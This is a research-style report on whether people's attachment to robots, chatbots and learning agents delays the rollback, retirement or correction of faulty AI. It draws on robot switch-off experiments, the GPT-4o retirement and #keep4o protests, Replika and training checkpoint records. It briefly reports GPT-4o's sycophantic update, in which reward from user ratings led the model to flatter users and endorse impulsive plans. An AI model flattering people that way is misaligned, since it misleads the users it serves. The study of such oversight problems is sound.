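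Attachment can encourage one kind of correction, repair, among owners of consumer robots. Oberlender and Erel summarise interviews by Kamino and colleagues with robot owners and sales and repair companies. Owners often called repairs "treatment" or "hospitalization". Companies have responded by sending constant updates on a robot's progress and offering funerals for robots they can't repair.

These owners wanted their robots fixed because they cared about those particular robots. Operators who think of an AI agent in the same way might welcome an edit that removes a faulty note but resist a rollback or retirement. The comparison is limited because an owner has good reason to want a broken robot working again, while an operator may not have noticed a fault in an AI agent, such as a habit of approving requests too quickly, or may even like it.

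### Feelings and actions

In several experiments, people felt bad about what they were doing to a robot and did it anyway. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which an experimenter urged participants to give a robot stronger and stronger electric shocks. The participants showed compassion for the robot, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 percent in the corresponding experiment with a human. The researchers also describe an experiment in which everyone followed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed as they did so.

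In *To kill a mockingbird robot* (2007), Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues tested whether a robot's intelligence changes how people destroy it. According to Oberlender and Erel, participants reported guilt and shame after destroying the smarter robot. Bartneck and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that practical and methodological problems compromised the data, so the study is weak evidence.

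All of these participants were following instructions. Horstmann and colleagues ran the only experiment here in which anyone left a robot on for good, and their experimenter merely offered the option of switching it off. Őrsi and colleagues combined a similar plea with a clear instruction and a reassurance, and every robot ended up off. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it matters for AI agents, because an operator who finds a fault often has nobody telling them to act and can put off the decision.

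The experiments also tested only single decisions by people who were new to the machine. None of the students in Őrsi and colleagues' study had used a humanoid robot before. Someone who pauses an agent every evening may soon do it without thinking, but a year of daily work with the agent could also create a bond that wouldn't form in ten minutes.

### Three possible causes of attachment

Operators might become attached to an agent because of its apparent personality, the work they have put into it, or what it has learned. The experiments cover the first two causes much better than the third.

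| Study | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues, *Daisy, Daisy* | Personality: cleverness and manner | Longer hesitation over a clever, agreeable robot, but everyone switched it off |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Personality: manner and an objection | The objection led 30 percent to leave the robot on, compared with 2 percent without it |
| Őrsi and colleagues | The person's authority over the robot | No significant difference in how many held back |
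| Oberlender and Erel | Personality: movement during shutdown | Far more negative descriptions of an abrupt stop |
| Groom | Labour, and the robot's shape | People felt closer to the robot they had built |
| You and Robert | Labour, and team identity | Both increased attachment; building had no correlation with speed |

Bartneck and colleagues came closest to putting a robot's learned state at risk, by warning players that its memory would disappear. Because they warned everyone, the experiment can't show whether the warning made a difference. Each player had also spent only eight minutes with the robot, and its cleverness came from a program that the researchers had set to a high or low level.

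The friendly robot in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment seemed to remember earlier parts of the conversation and knowledge it shared with the participant. Its friendly manner had no significant effect on whether people switched it off. However, its remarks about shared knowledge and earlier conversation were scripted, and it also told jokes and personal stories, so the separate effect of those remarks is unknown. None of the studies in the table varies what a machine has learned while keeping its personality and the person's labour the same.

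Continual learning combines all three causes of attachment, which are the agent's personality, the operator's labour and the agent's accumulated experience. An agent that remembers how its operator likes reports written will seem more considerate, and each correction adds to both the operator's labour and the learned state. Observing people who have used an agent for a year might therefore show that they are attached to it, but not why. The remedy depends on the cause. If personality is the cause, a developer could make the agent's tone more neutral, and if labour is the cause, a company could let someone other than the person who taught the agent decide on a rollback. Neither would help much if people become attached to the accumulated experience itself.

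### The missing experiment

To test the third cause, researchers would need agents that perform identically but have different learning histories, and the simplest way to get them is to give the agents the same files. Suppose each participant manages an agent that answers customers' questions for an online shop. All the agents use the same model, write in the same tone and have the same 200 notes. In one group, the agent wrote the notes itself during three months of work at the shop. In the other, someone copied those notes into a fresh agent the day before. Participants know which kind they have and see test results showing that both kinds work equally well. No participant has taught the agent anything.

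The researchers then reveal a fault, such as a tendency to promise refunds that the shop doesn't owe, and let participants choose whether to reset the agent. Each mistaken refund should reduce the participant's real pay, and so should the weaker performance of a reset agent while it catches up. This sets both H and R in dollars.

Participants might make two assumptions that could spoil the comparison. They might think notes copied yesterday would be easy to copy again, which would lower R in that group, so the researchers would have to rule out restoring the notes in either group. They might also expect an agent with real experience to improve faster, so the researchers should give both kinds of agent the same ability to learn from then on, tell participants so, and ask what they expect.

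Each participant could then state the smallest expected harm that would make them reset the agent. The researchers would draw a level of harm at random and reset the agent if it was at least as large as the participant's answer, so participants would have no reason to exaggerate. Suppose a reset costs $10 in lost pay. If the group with copied notes would reset at $11 of expected harm on average and the group with the experienced agent at $14, the learning history adds $3 to A. The $1 above the cost of a reset in the first group would come from something else, such as a general reluctance to change anything.

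An experiment that measured only whether participants chose to reset would need many more people. Reliably detecting a drop from 70 to 60 percent in the share who reset would take about 350 participants in each group. The six experiments in the table had about 440 participants in total.

The same design could test the other two causes. To test labour, researchers could borrow Groom's method and have everyone spend the same hours teaching an agent. Half would then manage their own agent, and half would manage one that a stranger had taught but that had identical notes. To test personality, they could give some agents a warm, chatty style and others a terse one. Combining all three factors would take eight groups and would show whether the causes strengthen each other. The study should run for weeks, since a bond that depends on shared experience may take that long to form.

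In another version, the fault could harm customers instead of the participants, as it often would at a real company. Participants who cared little about strangers would then tolerate more harm whichever group they were in, so only the difference between groups would measure attachment.

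## What happened when chatbots were reverted or withdrawn

Participants in the robot experiments could switch the robot off but had known it for only a few minutes. People who talk to a chatbot every day have months to grow attached to it, but only the developer can change or withdraw the model. Several developers have done so since 2023. Some met strong protests, and sometimes the developer gave in. These cases are the closest thing to field evidence on attachment to AI systems, and they include the responses of those with the power to decide.

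### GPT-4o from launch to retirement

OpenAI added GPT-4o to its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. It was the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI kept adjusting the model's personality and helpfulness during that time, and one of these updates went badly wrong.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it,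 so the company released it.

By Sunday, staff could see that the model was behaving badly. That night they tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an early statement on the rollback, attributes the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

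On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed the decision within 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), it restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers.

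The restored service differed slightly from the old one. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models mid-conversation when the topic became sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks. It said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. It added that this feedback had shaped improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Shortly before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were in revolt again, partly because the newer model seemed cold.

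This time OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o, on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and existing conversations would continue with newer models. Posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, higher than in August, and then declined.

### Why the rollback took days and the retirement took months

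OpenAI undid the April update about four days after finishing its release, but GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months after OpenAI first tried to remove it. Attachment could explain much of the difference, although the two cases also differ in other ways. Nobody had time to grow attached to the April version, whereas people had been using GPT-4o for up to 15 months.

In April, OpenAI was correcting a specific fault that it considered a possible danger to users' mental health, whereas in August it was replacing an older product with one it considered better. Safety was also a concern in August, because OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. But it did not present the older model as too dangerous to keep running, so the expected harm H from keeping it may have seemed modest. Switching sensitive conversations to other models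 would have reduced that harm further, making it easier to wait.

The replacements also differed. In April, users got back a version they had been using the week before, so the rollback caused them almost no disruption. In August, they got an unfamiliar model. Lai describes professionals who had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building ways of working around them. Having to repeat that work is a real burden, even for someone with no feelings about the model. If OpenAI is right about its newer models, that burden had shrunk by January.

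Revenue gives a developer another reason to delay retiring a model. Suppose that removing GPT-4o would make 100,000 attached subscribers cancel, and that each would otherwise have paid $20 a month for six more months. OpenAI would lose $12 million. Users' attachment can therefore delay a model's retirement even if nobody at the developer shares it. OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o only for paying customers fits this explanation.

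*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) argues that attachment can lead developers to keep older models longer than is technically best. The GPT-4o record is consistent with this, but a six-month transition is not unusual in itself. Wu cites research on ordinary software recommending that companies warn customers and tell them about alternatives before removing an interface their programs depend on. By that standard, the abrupt removal of GPT-4o in August was more unusual.

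### No public snapshot of the last version

GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers connect their own software to its models. But the API's fixed copies of GPT-4o did not include the version people had been using in ChatGPT, so even a determined user could not have kept talking to that version there.

OpenAI offers some models as dated snapshots, which don't change after release. It offered the updated ChatGPT version of GPT-4o only as "chatgpt-4o-latest", and said in March 2025 that it planned to bring the same improvements to a dated model. It removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" on 17 February 2026, four days after the retirement. Wu found in August 2026 that OpenAI had still not released the dated model, and that the most recent dated snapshot was from November 2024.

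A user who went back to that snapshot would lose the changes OpenAI had made over the following year. OpenAI may have kept the later weights without offering them to customers, but users could not rely on an unpublished copy, so for them the retirement was close to permanent.

### What the protesters said

Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted them using definitions that Wu had written and refined in trial rounds. It set aside posts too vague to interpret, leaving 57,419, and recorded each remaining post's main theme, up to two reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and any specific demands.

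About 40 percent of the remaining posts gave an explicit reason:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| Lack of an equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% |

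The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many posts gave two reasons. Only the first row clearly describes attachment. A person who says that no other model does the job as well may only mean that the model is hard to replace, and one who objects to how OpenAI made the decision may not care much about the model itself. Among posts that made a demand, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, the most common demand, and 42 percent asked for continued access.

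Of the reasons people gave, personalised support and shared history comes closest to learned state. Of the 2,597 posts that gave this reason, 62.7 percent also mentioned trust or the relationship, compared with 36.7 percent of all posts that gave any reason. People who valued what had built up over time therefore tended to describe it as part of a relationship. The two categories are hard to tell apart, though, because a remark such as "it remembers what I've been through" fits both.

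One possible reason few people mentioned shared history is that they weren't about to lose all of it. OpenAI kept their old conversations and moved them to a newer model. By contrast, an operator who wipes a learning agent keeps the model and deletes the history. The GPT-4o protests are therefore a poor guide to how people would react to losing an agent's learned state.

Reactions to the loss of GPT-4o suggest that keeping a chatbot's records isn't always enough for users to accept its replacement as the same chatbot. Some users had named their chatbot and believed that it existed only on GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one of them wrote. If an operator copies an agent's notes into a newer model, colleagues may likewise consider it a different agent, even if it has all the information the old one had.

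Lai studied 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed and then restored GPT-4o. Two researchers read every post. About 27 percent expressed relational attachment, and 13 percent described practical dependence, such as building a business around the model. Nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment. Someone who relies on an AI agent at work may therefore have trouble separating its usefulness from their feelings about it.

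Lai also found that of the 31 posts that described users as forced or used similarly strong language, 52 percent appealed to rights or choice, compared with about 15 percent of the others. These posts were no more likely than the others to express grief or friendship. Some of the protest was therefore about control, and OpenAI could perhaps have reduced that part by leaving GPT-4o available for a while.

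Naito's study covers only 150 posts from the first 48 hours. It found attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. Naito attributes the difference to culture, but people who post in different languages also differ in other ways, such as their age and how they use X.

| Study | Posts | Who classified them | Share expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150, from 8 to 9 August 2025 | Naito and GPT-5-Thinking | 78% in Japanese, 38% in English |
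| Lai | 1,482, from 6 to 14 August 2025 | Two researchers | 27% |
| Wu | 57,419, from August 2025 to March 2026 | GPT-4o mini | 15% |

Of all interpretable posts in Wu, including those that gave no reason, 15 percent gave trust or the relationship as a reason. This figure is a fairer comparison with Lai than the 36.7 percent. The definitions of attachment become stricter over time, which may explain some of the apparent decline. Naito placed ambiguous posts in the more emotional category and Lai counted any expression of attachment, while Wu counted it only when someone used it as an argument for keeping the model.

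### Whose reactions the studies capture

All three studies cover people who chose to post, and most users who accepted the change had little reason to use a protest hashtag. In Lai's sample, the ten most active accounts wrote 28 percent of the posts. Accounts in Wu's sample posted almost ten times each on average, so 36.7 percent of posts could represent a much larger or smaller share of people. Public posts may also exaggerate grief, because a dramatic message puts more pressure on a company.

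Using a language model to classify posts adds another source of error. So far Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, not of themes or demands, by comparing how five models and one person coded 200 posts. Agreement between the person and the majority of the models was moderate, and among the six main reasons it was lowest for personalised support and shared history. The broad finding that people gave many different reasons is more reliable than any single percentage.

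Human coding has problems too. Lai's two researchers agreed on about 95 percent of their labels, but many labels were rare, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement averaged about 0.51 on a standard scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.93 on another measure that rare labels affect less.

OpenAI's figure of 0.1 percent of users is hard to interpret as a measure of how common attachment was, because OpenAI doesn't say exactly which users it counted. If the total was the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, 0.1 percent would be 500,000 people, about 80 times the number of accounts in Wu's study.

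The figure is also a share of all users, including free users, who could no longer choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid for a subscription, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers. The figure leaves out people who used the model only once or twice a week, and people who stopped using it after the system began switching their conversations to other models. Some of the people it includes may have chosen GPT-4o out of habit or for a particular task. It measures how many people used the old model, which OpenAI needed to know when deciding whether to keep running it, but not how strongly they felt about it.

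### Whether the newer models were worse

If the newer models did everything GPT-4o had done, attachment would explain most of the protesters' sense of loss. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the common complaint that the newer models lacked empathy. They wrote 14 emotional conversations about topics such as grief, loneliness and thoughts of suicide, and ran each one five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A language model then scored the 2,100 responses from 1 to 10.

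| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was not statistically significant, but the test may have missed what users cared about. No human rated the responses, and the scoring software comes from Michael Keeman's company. All the models scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for differences. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller version of GPT-5, so paying subscribers may have been comparing GPT-4o with a different model. OpenAI accepted that people preferred GPT-4o's warmth and changed its later models in response, so the protesters probably noticed a real difference in style.

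The other two scores are relevant to the harm from keeping GPT-4o. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o was better at avoiding unsafe advice. So the results don't show whether keeping GPT-4o for another six months did more harm than good, especially as OpenAI was already moving some sensitive conversations to other models.

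Keeman and Keeman suggest that people loved GPT-4o because it was less consistent. Its best responses may have been unusually moving, and people remember such responses better than average ones. A person in crisis may not notice when the model fails to recognize the crisis. This explanation is speculative. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either, yet o4-mini did not inspire the same devotion. The operator of an agent used at work could similarly remember the day it rescued a project but never hear about a customer it misled.

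### Replika and the loss of a personality

Companion services are more like a learning agent than GPT-4o is, because users customise a character and build a history with it over months or years. Replika, an app that lets people create an AI friend or partner, is the best-documented case.

On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka, which makes Replika, strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide. Chatbots that had flirted with users the day before now replied, "let's change the subject." Users called the change heartbreaking, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

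*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. After Replika removed roleplay, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of the previous year, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal is a likely cause of the increase.

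De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale, users rated how much they expected to mourn at 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They did not expect to be significantly more disappointed by losing their Replika than by losing a favourite app or car. Mourning set the AI companion apart, which suggests that they saw its loss as more than an inconvenience. The researchers recruited participants through Replika's official online communities, which probably attract its most devoted users.

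The Replika change left the companion in place but altered how it behaved. De Freitas and colleagues think users felt that their original companion was gone. They point to research showing that when people judge whether someone is still the same person, changes in moral character or personality matter most, and memory loss matters less. If people judge AI agents the same way, a rollback that deletes three months of notes but keeps the agent's manner could upset them less than a new model that has every note but a different manner. An operator's attachment might then have little to do with what the agent has learned.

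Memory does matter to some people, however. One user in a later study complained that a platform had wiped a companion's memories "of us and our bond". Shared memories may also be part of a companion's personality, since a companion that has forgotten every private joke no longer talks the same way.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that people feel a loss when an update changes several of the traits by which they recognise a companion and they can't fit the changes into their existing picture of it. If so, a continually learning agent may drift far from its tested behaviour in steps small enough for its operator to accept, while a rollback undoes all of them at once. The operator could then feel that the rollback had changed the agent, even though it only reversed earlier changes.

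### Soulmate and attempts to rebuild a companion

Soulmate, another companion app, shut down in 2023. Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 of its users around the time of the shutdown. According to the summary of the study in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), most of these users found the loss emotionally complex, and they often called it a death, sometimes meaning it literally. Many tried to recreate their companion on another service.

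How people coped depended partly on what they thought the companion was. According to Lai's summary of the same study, those who saw it as portable tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who saw it as part of the app mourned a permanent death. Wu found little interest in moving elsewhere among the #keep4o protesters. Only 2.3 percent of interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives. One likely reason is that OpenAI could still bring GPT-4o back, so protest had a chance of working.

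*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied how people on five Reddit forums made sense of such endings. A language model picked out 86,551 posts that seemed relevant, and the researchers analysed about 800 by hand. Many users distinguished between their companion and the technology that ran it. "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," one wrote, naming a rival service. To move a companion, people copied old conversations, descriptions of its character and saved memories into a new system.

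This is similar to an operator exporting an agent's text memory to a successor. If people believe those files contain what they value, retiring the old system may not feel like much of a loss. This belief can help even if it's wrong, because someone who accepts the copy as their companion has less to grieve for. At work, however, an operator should test whether the successor does the job as well, since it could act convincingly like the old agent but lack some of its knowledge.

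Copying can also keep people from moving on. Users who thought a loss was reversible tended to keep trying to repair it. One repeatedly loaded old letters and conversations into a new chatbot, expecting it to fail again, and described the habit as an addiction. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that people who saw the loss as final more often reflected on it and accepted it. Their summary of response patterns is less clear, because it also lists repeated repair attempts for losses that users considered permanent.

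A saved copy could make an agent easier to switch off, because the operator knows it can be restored. It could also tempt the operator to keep restoring a faulty agent in the hope that one more edit will fix it.

### Distress as a cost of withdrawal

Do and colleagues studied 30 changes and closures on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They compared the language of Reddit posts before and after each event, using other communities to account for wider trends. Immediately after the events, posts expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts. Increases in several measures were larger when a change removed features that sustained the relationship, and when the platform did little to help people through the transition.

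These results exaggerate how often changes to a chatbot cause distress. Do and colleagues required a documented negative reaction before including an event, unless the event cut off access to the companion. The results also describe whole communities, so some of the increase could come from upset people posting more while contented ones stayed quiet.

Even so, the distress may be serious enough to count in the decision. A developer who postpones a withdrawal because some users might harm themselves is responding to a real risk, even though it exists only because people are attached to the system. The developer still has to weigh that risk against the harm from keeping the system running, which may affect the same people.

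In 2025, Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters, barred people under 18 from open-ended chat after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and the lawsuits that followed. Some of them found losing access highly distressing, but the company could not protect everyone.

### When the user is also the operator

| Case | What users lost | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic roleplay | Restored it after seven weeks for earlier users |
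| Soulmate, 2023 | The whole service | Closed it permanently |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | GPT-4o | Restored it for paying users |
| Character.AI, late 2025 | Open-ended chat for people under 18 | Went ahead |
| ChatGPT, February 2026 | GPT-4o | Went ahead |

Both reversals favoured existing customers. Erotic roleplay had been a paid feature at Replika, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for subscribers. Five cases that made the news can't establish a rule, but they are consistent with developers giving way when refusing would cost them money, and holding firm when the legal risk is high or few people still use the old system.

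None of these cases involved a continually learning agent. GPT-4o's weights did not change as people talked to it, and all users shared the same weights, so retiring it did not destroy a model that had learned from one particular user. Soulmate's closure is a closer match because each user's companion had its own history, but the users could not have prevented the closure.

At a company that runs its own agent, the engineer who has worked with the agent for a year can also decide whether to roll it back, so attachment can affect the decision directly, without a protest. But the company loses money when the agent's mistakes lead to refunds, lawsuits or lost customers, which gives it a reason to roll the agent back that the #keep4o protesters didn't have.

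Delays caused by operator attachment would also be much harder to see. OpenAI's reversal was public because thousands of people had demanded it. If an engineer puts off a rollback for three weeks because the agent has been so helpful, no public campaign will reveal the delay, and colleagues may think the engineer was just being careful. To find such cases, researchers would have to compare the date someone first reported a fault with the date someone acted on it, then investigate what happened in between.

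## Checkpoint and rollback practice in model training and agent memory

Teams that train large models have published records of how often they returned to an earlier checkpoint and how much training they discarded. Although they had usually spent far more on their models than a company spends teaching one agent, several went back dozens of times, partly because their tools made it routine.

### What a training checkpoint stores

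At each step of training, a language model predicts the next token throughout a large batch of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the error, or loss. A checkpoint stores the weights and the optimizer state, a set of running averages that help determine how far each weight moves at the next step. It usually also records the run's position in the data, so training can resume from the same place.

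According to *All is Not Lost* (2025), a checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights is roughly 700 gigabytes and can take more than 20 minutes to send to remote storage. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that large training runs typically save a checkpoint every 30 minutes.

The interval between checkpoints is a compromise between time spent saving and work lost to failures. Suppose saving pauses training for one minute and a machine fails every eight hours. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, saving takes about 3 percent of the time, and each failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average, or another 3 percent. With a checkpoint every 10 minutes, the loss from failures falls to about 1 percent, but saving takes about 9 percent.

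To return to a checkpoint, engineers stop the run, load the saved state onto the machines and resume training from there. After a hardware failure, they can use the latest checkpoint. If the training itself has gone wrong, the latest checkpoint may already contain the problem, so they load an earlier one. They may also change the settings or skip some data, because an identical run could fail in the same way.

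### How often training teams go back

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a model with 175 billion weights on 992 processors. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. The loss also diverged several times, meaning it rose and did not recover. When this happened, the team lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They chose checkpoints where certain internal measurements still looked healthy, even if a more recent one was available.

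Google had similar trouble with PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the loss spiked about 20 times, and that the team went back to about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. Not every large run needs such rollbacks. *BLOOM* (2022) reports a single spike in training a model with 176 billion weights, which recovered quickly.

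The most detailed recent record is *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained six models. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and counted a rollback whenever a run went back by more than that many steps.

| Model size (weights) | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback | Share of the run's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 3 | 6,005 steps | 1.0% |
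| 3.7 billion | 1 | 453 steps | 0.04% |
| 7 billion | 43 | 22,124 steps | 2.0% |
| 32 billion | 13 | 2,747 steps | 0.2% |
| 36 billion | 5 | 2,072 steps | 0.2% |
| 375 billion | 40 | 4,217 steps | 0.9% |

The deepest rollback of the largest model discarded what the model had learned from about 140 billion tokens of text. But this was less than 1 percent of the run, and the team still had the text, so the model could learn from it again.

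Many of these decisions were automated. Every 30 minutes, a monitor checked the recent loss values. If the loss had stayed above a fixed level for 10 steps in a row and risen well above it at least once, the monitor restarted training from the last checkpoint before the rise. In an earlier project, *K2-V2* (2025), the same team had let training continue through a narrow spike and rolled back after a cluster of wide ones.

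The monitor could not select an earlier checkpoint on its own when a restart failed. Late in the first phase of training the largest model, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from the nearest checkpoint several times and usually failed again at almost the same step, until a rollback of about 3,500 steps got it past that point. About a thousand steps later, the run restarted from one checkpoint more than 40 times before a rollback to an earlier one solved the problem.

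The software made 40 futile attempts to save the last few hundred steps because it was following a simple rule. The K2 Team had deliberately set no limit on attempts, so that repeated failures would draw an engineer's attention to the checkpoint. From outside, this might look like escalation of commitment. An organisation can therefore appear reluctant to give up recent progress because of how it has configured its tools.

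In these records, people readily discard expensive training when the fault appears within minutes as a single number, the lost learning is easy to recreate, and no customers depend on the model yet. Under the decision rule for rollbacks, the harm H is then obvious and the replacement cost R is small. Neither is true of an agent that has gradually become too lenient with refunds. The records also include only the rollbacks that took place, so they give no measure of how often engineers should have rolled back but didn't.

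### Ten months of surgery on OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, is a case closer to a long-lived agent. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained it from June 2018 to April 2019 while the game, the agent's inputs and the neural network kept changing. After each major change, the team modified the existing network and continued training it instead of starting again. They called this surgery and did it successfully more than 20 times.

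The team designed each operation to change the network without losing skill. Suppose part of the network computes 2*a* − *b* from two inputs, and the team wants to add a third, *c*, such as the time until certain characters appear. If they give *c* a starting weight of zero, the result is 2*a* − *b* + 0 × *c*, which equals the original result, so the agent plays exactly as before. Further training can then adjust the new weight if the information is useful.

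Other changes were harder, such as doubling the size of the network's main layer. Setting the new weights to zero would have left the new units identical to one another, so they could never learn different things. The team instead used small random values, choosing the largest that did not noticeably weaken the agent's play.

Giving an agent new actions could also make it play worse. OpenAI Five had relied on a fixed script to decide when to pay to bring a dead character back. When the team gave the network full control of this decision all at once, it chose badly, and the agent began adapting its whole strategy to games full of such mistakes. The team learned to phase in new features, starting with a small share of practice games. If the agent's skill fell, they reversed the change and tried again more slowly.

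Surgery left obsolete inputs in OpenAI Five because the team had no good way to remove parts of the network without changing how the agent played. The team set these inputs to constant values. A company that keeps adapting one agent for years could likewise have to work around old decisions that a new agent would not inherit.

### Rerun, the fresh agent

After OpenAI Five beat the world champions, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game, the network and the training code.

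| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 180 days of training, spread over ten months | About two months |
| Computation | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days | 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days |
| Major changes during training | More than 20 | None |
| Results | Beat the world champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of 7,257 public games | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. These figures cover only the computation that updated the weights, about 30 percent of the cost of training. Rerun was still improving when the team stopped training it, while Berner and colleagues report that the older agent had levelled off at a lower skill level.

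A fifth of the computation spent on OpenAI Five was enough to train a much stronger agent. By the end of the original ten months of training, anyone who valued the weights by the computation spent on them would therefore have overestimated the computation needed to replace them more than fivefold. Most of the lasting value of those ten months was in what the team had learned about the game, the code and the training settings, all of which they would have kept even if they had deleted the old weights.

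This suggests that operators can overestimate what a wipe would destroy. Suppose a company spends a year correcting an agent that handles complaints, and in the process develops a clear refund policy, better instructions and thorough tests. A fresh agent with all three might soon outperform the old one. The operator would have to try it to find out, because the old agent may also know things that nobody wrote down.

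But Rerun doesn't show that the team was wrong to keep OpenAI Five going. They could not have trained Rerun at the start, because they did not yet have the final design. If each of 20 restarts had taken two months, the project would have taken 40 months instead of ten, although the team would probably have made fewer changes then. They also needed a strong agent at all times to test features that matter only in skilled play. They switched to a new version of the game eight days before facing the champions, which left no time to start again.

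A single restart might have been worthwhile. The team listed no major changes between 23 January and 5 April 2019, so a new agent started in late January might have caught up by late March, in time to adapt to the new version of the game before the match on 13 April. But the team may not yet have known the training settings that made Rerun work so well, and abandoning a strong agent shortly before a public match would have been risky. It is unclear from the record whether the team kept the agent too long. The reasons they gave for keeping it were time and money.

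Rerun could also generate as many practice games as it needed, but a company can't ask its customers to repeat last year's conversations. Unless the company kept records of them, the replacement cost would be much higher than the comparison with Rerun suggests.

### Systems that learn continuously

OpenAI Five also helps test whether continual learning in itself makes rollback rare. The agent trained for only 180 of the project's 296 days, a difference Berner and colleagues attribute to restarts and reverts. The team also undid some surgeries because training failed afterwards. They were therefore willing to discard recent learning while keeping the agent as a whole.

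OpenAI Five was a research project for most of its existence, with no customers to disappoint. Cursor's coding model, Composer, is a closer match to a commercial agent because it learns from people's everyday use. Each new set of weights is effectively a snapshot, and Cursor has little reason to hesitate over going back one version, since that would undo only about five hours of learning. But if a fault took two weeks to discover, more than 60 versions could separate the last good one from the current one.

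Frequent retraining is also an alternative to rollback. Cursor dealt with Composer's broken commands by changing the model's training rules, which kept everything else it had learned. A company that rarely rolls back may therefore be correcting its model just as promptly by retraining it, although customers still encounter the fault until the new training works.

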